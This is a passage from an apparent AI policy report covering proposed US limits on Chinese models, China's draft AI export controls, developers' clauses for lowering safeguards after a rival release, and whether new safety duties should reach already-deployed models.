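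The chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. A ban soon would cost less than a ban in 2030 because fewer companies would depend on the models. If Congress waits, companies that use the models will have a stronger case for a long transition exemption, because they can point to their dependence and the cost of retrofitting their systems. The warning that removal will take years therefore supports acting early, but in a few years companies could cite the same estimate to ask for more time.

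#### China's draft export controls

China faces the opposite question of how to control models that people abroad have already downloaded. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

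The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. This gives up little control, since banning exports of a model anyone can download would achieve nothing. Open-source exports would get simpler licensing, which suggests China wants to keep some control over new releases without stopping them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

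An exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to publish early. A company that expects a strict licence for its next model might release the weights before the final list appears. Registration reduces that risk because officials would at least hear about the export before it happens.

### When a rival has released a comparable model

Once a capability is freely available, developers can argue that withholding it no longer protects anyone. Several include versions of this argument in their safety frameworks as baseline clauses, separate from the one in the EU's code of practice.

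OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic might similarly lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

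Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) includes a comparison with other available models in its definition of risk. Its highest thresholds apply when a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, which a new Meta model would not do if another available model already made that outcome possible.

This reasoning is sound for one company at a time, but it can fail when several companies follow it. If a terrorist can get the same help from a free model, a strict filter on a second model mostly burdens legitimate users, such as biology students. Suppose five companies follow this rule and the first to release a model gives it a weak filter. Each of the other four can correctly say that weakening its own filter adds little risk, and all five filters end up weak. If the first company later repairs its filter, the terrorist can use any of the other models. OpenAI's condition that it stay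 stricter than its rival slows this process but doesn't prevent it, because a filter can be stricter than a very weak one and still be weak.

The state laws also give baseline clauses legal force. California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that uses a clause already in its framework is complying with the law. If it instead rewrites the framework to lower its safeguards, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

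The states apply a stricter baseline in their own definitions. They do not count the risk from information a model provides if people can get it in substantially similar form from a public source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore discount instructions that appear in a library book, but not those available only from a rival's chatbot. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) uses the same words. This wording prevents one careless release from excusing later models that provide the same information. It applies only to information, so it does not settle how to treat a model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself.

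The distinction may become harder to maintain. If someone posts instructions written by a chatbot on a public website, a developer could argue that the website is now the source. A court would then have to decide whether "source" means the place where people find the instructions or the model that first produced them.

### Whether new duties should reach deployed models

The best reason to apply a new duty to deployed models is that people are already using them. A model with a hundred million users can do more harm next month than a new model with a thousand. If only new models need a safety assessment, developers also have a reason to release models before the requirement takes effect and to describe later versions as updates.

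Compliance is much cheaper for hosted AI models than for most older technologies. The owner of a coal plant had to fit a scrubber to each boiler, and a bank must replace its cash machines one by one. An AI company can put a new filter or monitoring system in front of a hosted model once for all users, and it can often write a report from records it already has. If the model cannot meet a new requirement, the company can withdraw it without scrapping any equipment, and will usually have a newer model to offer.

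Customers may still object. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Businesses can have more practical objections, such as a hospital that has tested its software with one model, may need months to test a replacement, and could have its work interrupted by an abrupt withdrawal. These are reasons for notice, and perhaps for a transition exemption of several months, but not for an indefinite one.

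A stronger objection is that full assessments take scarce experts away from newer and more capable models. Suppose assessing an old model costs $2 million, takes two months, and leads to changes that prevent an expected $300,000 of harm a month. The assessment pays for itself about seven months after those changes are made. If the developer plans to retire the model in six months, the assessment will prevent only four months of harm, worth $1.2 million, so it is not worth doing. If the model will stay on sale for two years, the assessment will prevent $6.6 million of harm and is clearly worthwhile.

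The regulator can't know which case applies, because only the developer knows its plans, and those may change. The law could solve much of this problem by requiring an assessment of any model still on sale nine months after the duty begins. Developers that meant to retire a model would do so by then, and those that kept one would have to pay for the assessment. Outsiders could check whether a model was still available after the deadline by trying to use it.

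Duties that cost little to meet, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, do not need this delay and can apply to every model from the first day, as they do in California. Catastrophic risk assessments could also be required sooner for the most capable existing models, because a single failure might cost far more than the assessment.

A fixed date works badly for open weights, because people who have downloaded a model can keep using it after the developer takes down the download page. The duty would have to fall on companies that still host or sell the model. They can test it and add filters to their own services, but they often lack the original training records. The duty would still not reach private users, so only a check before the developer publishes the weights can cover every copy.
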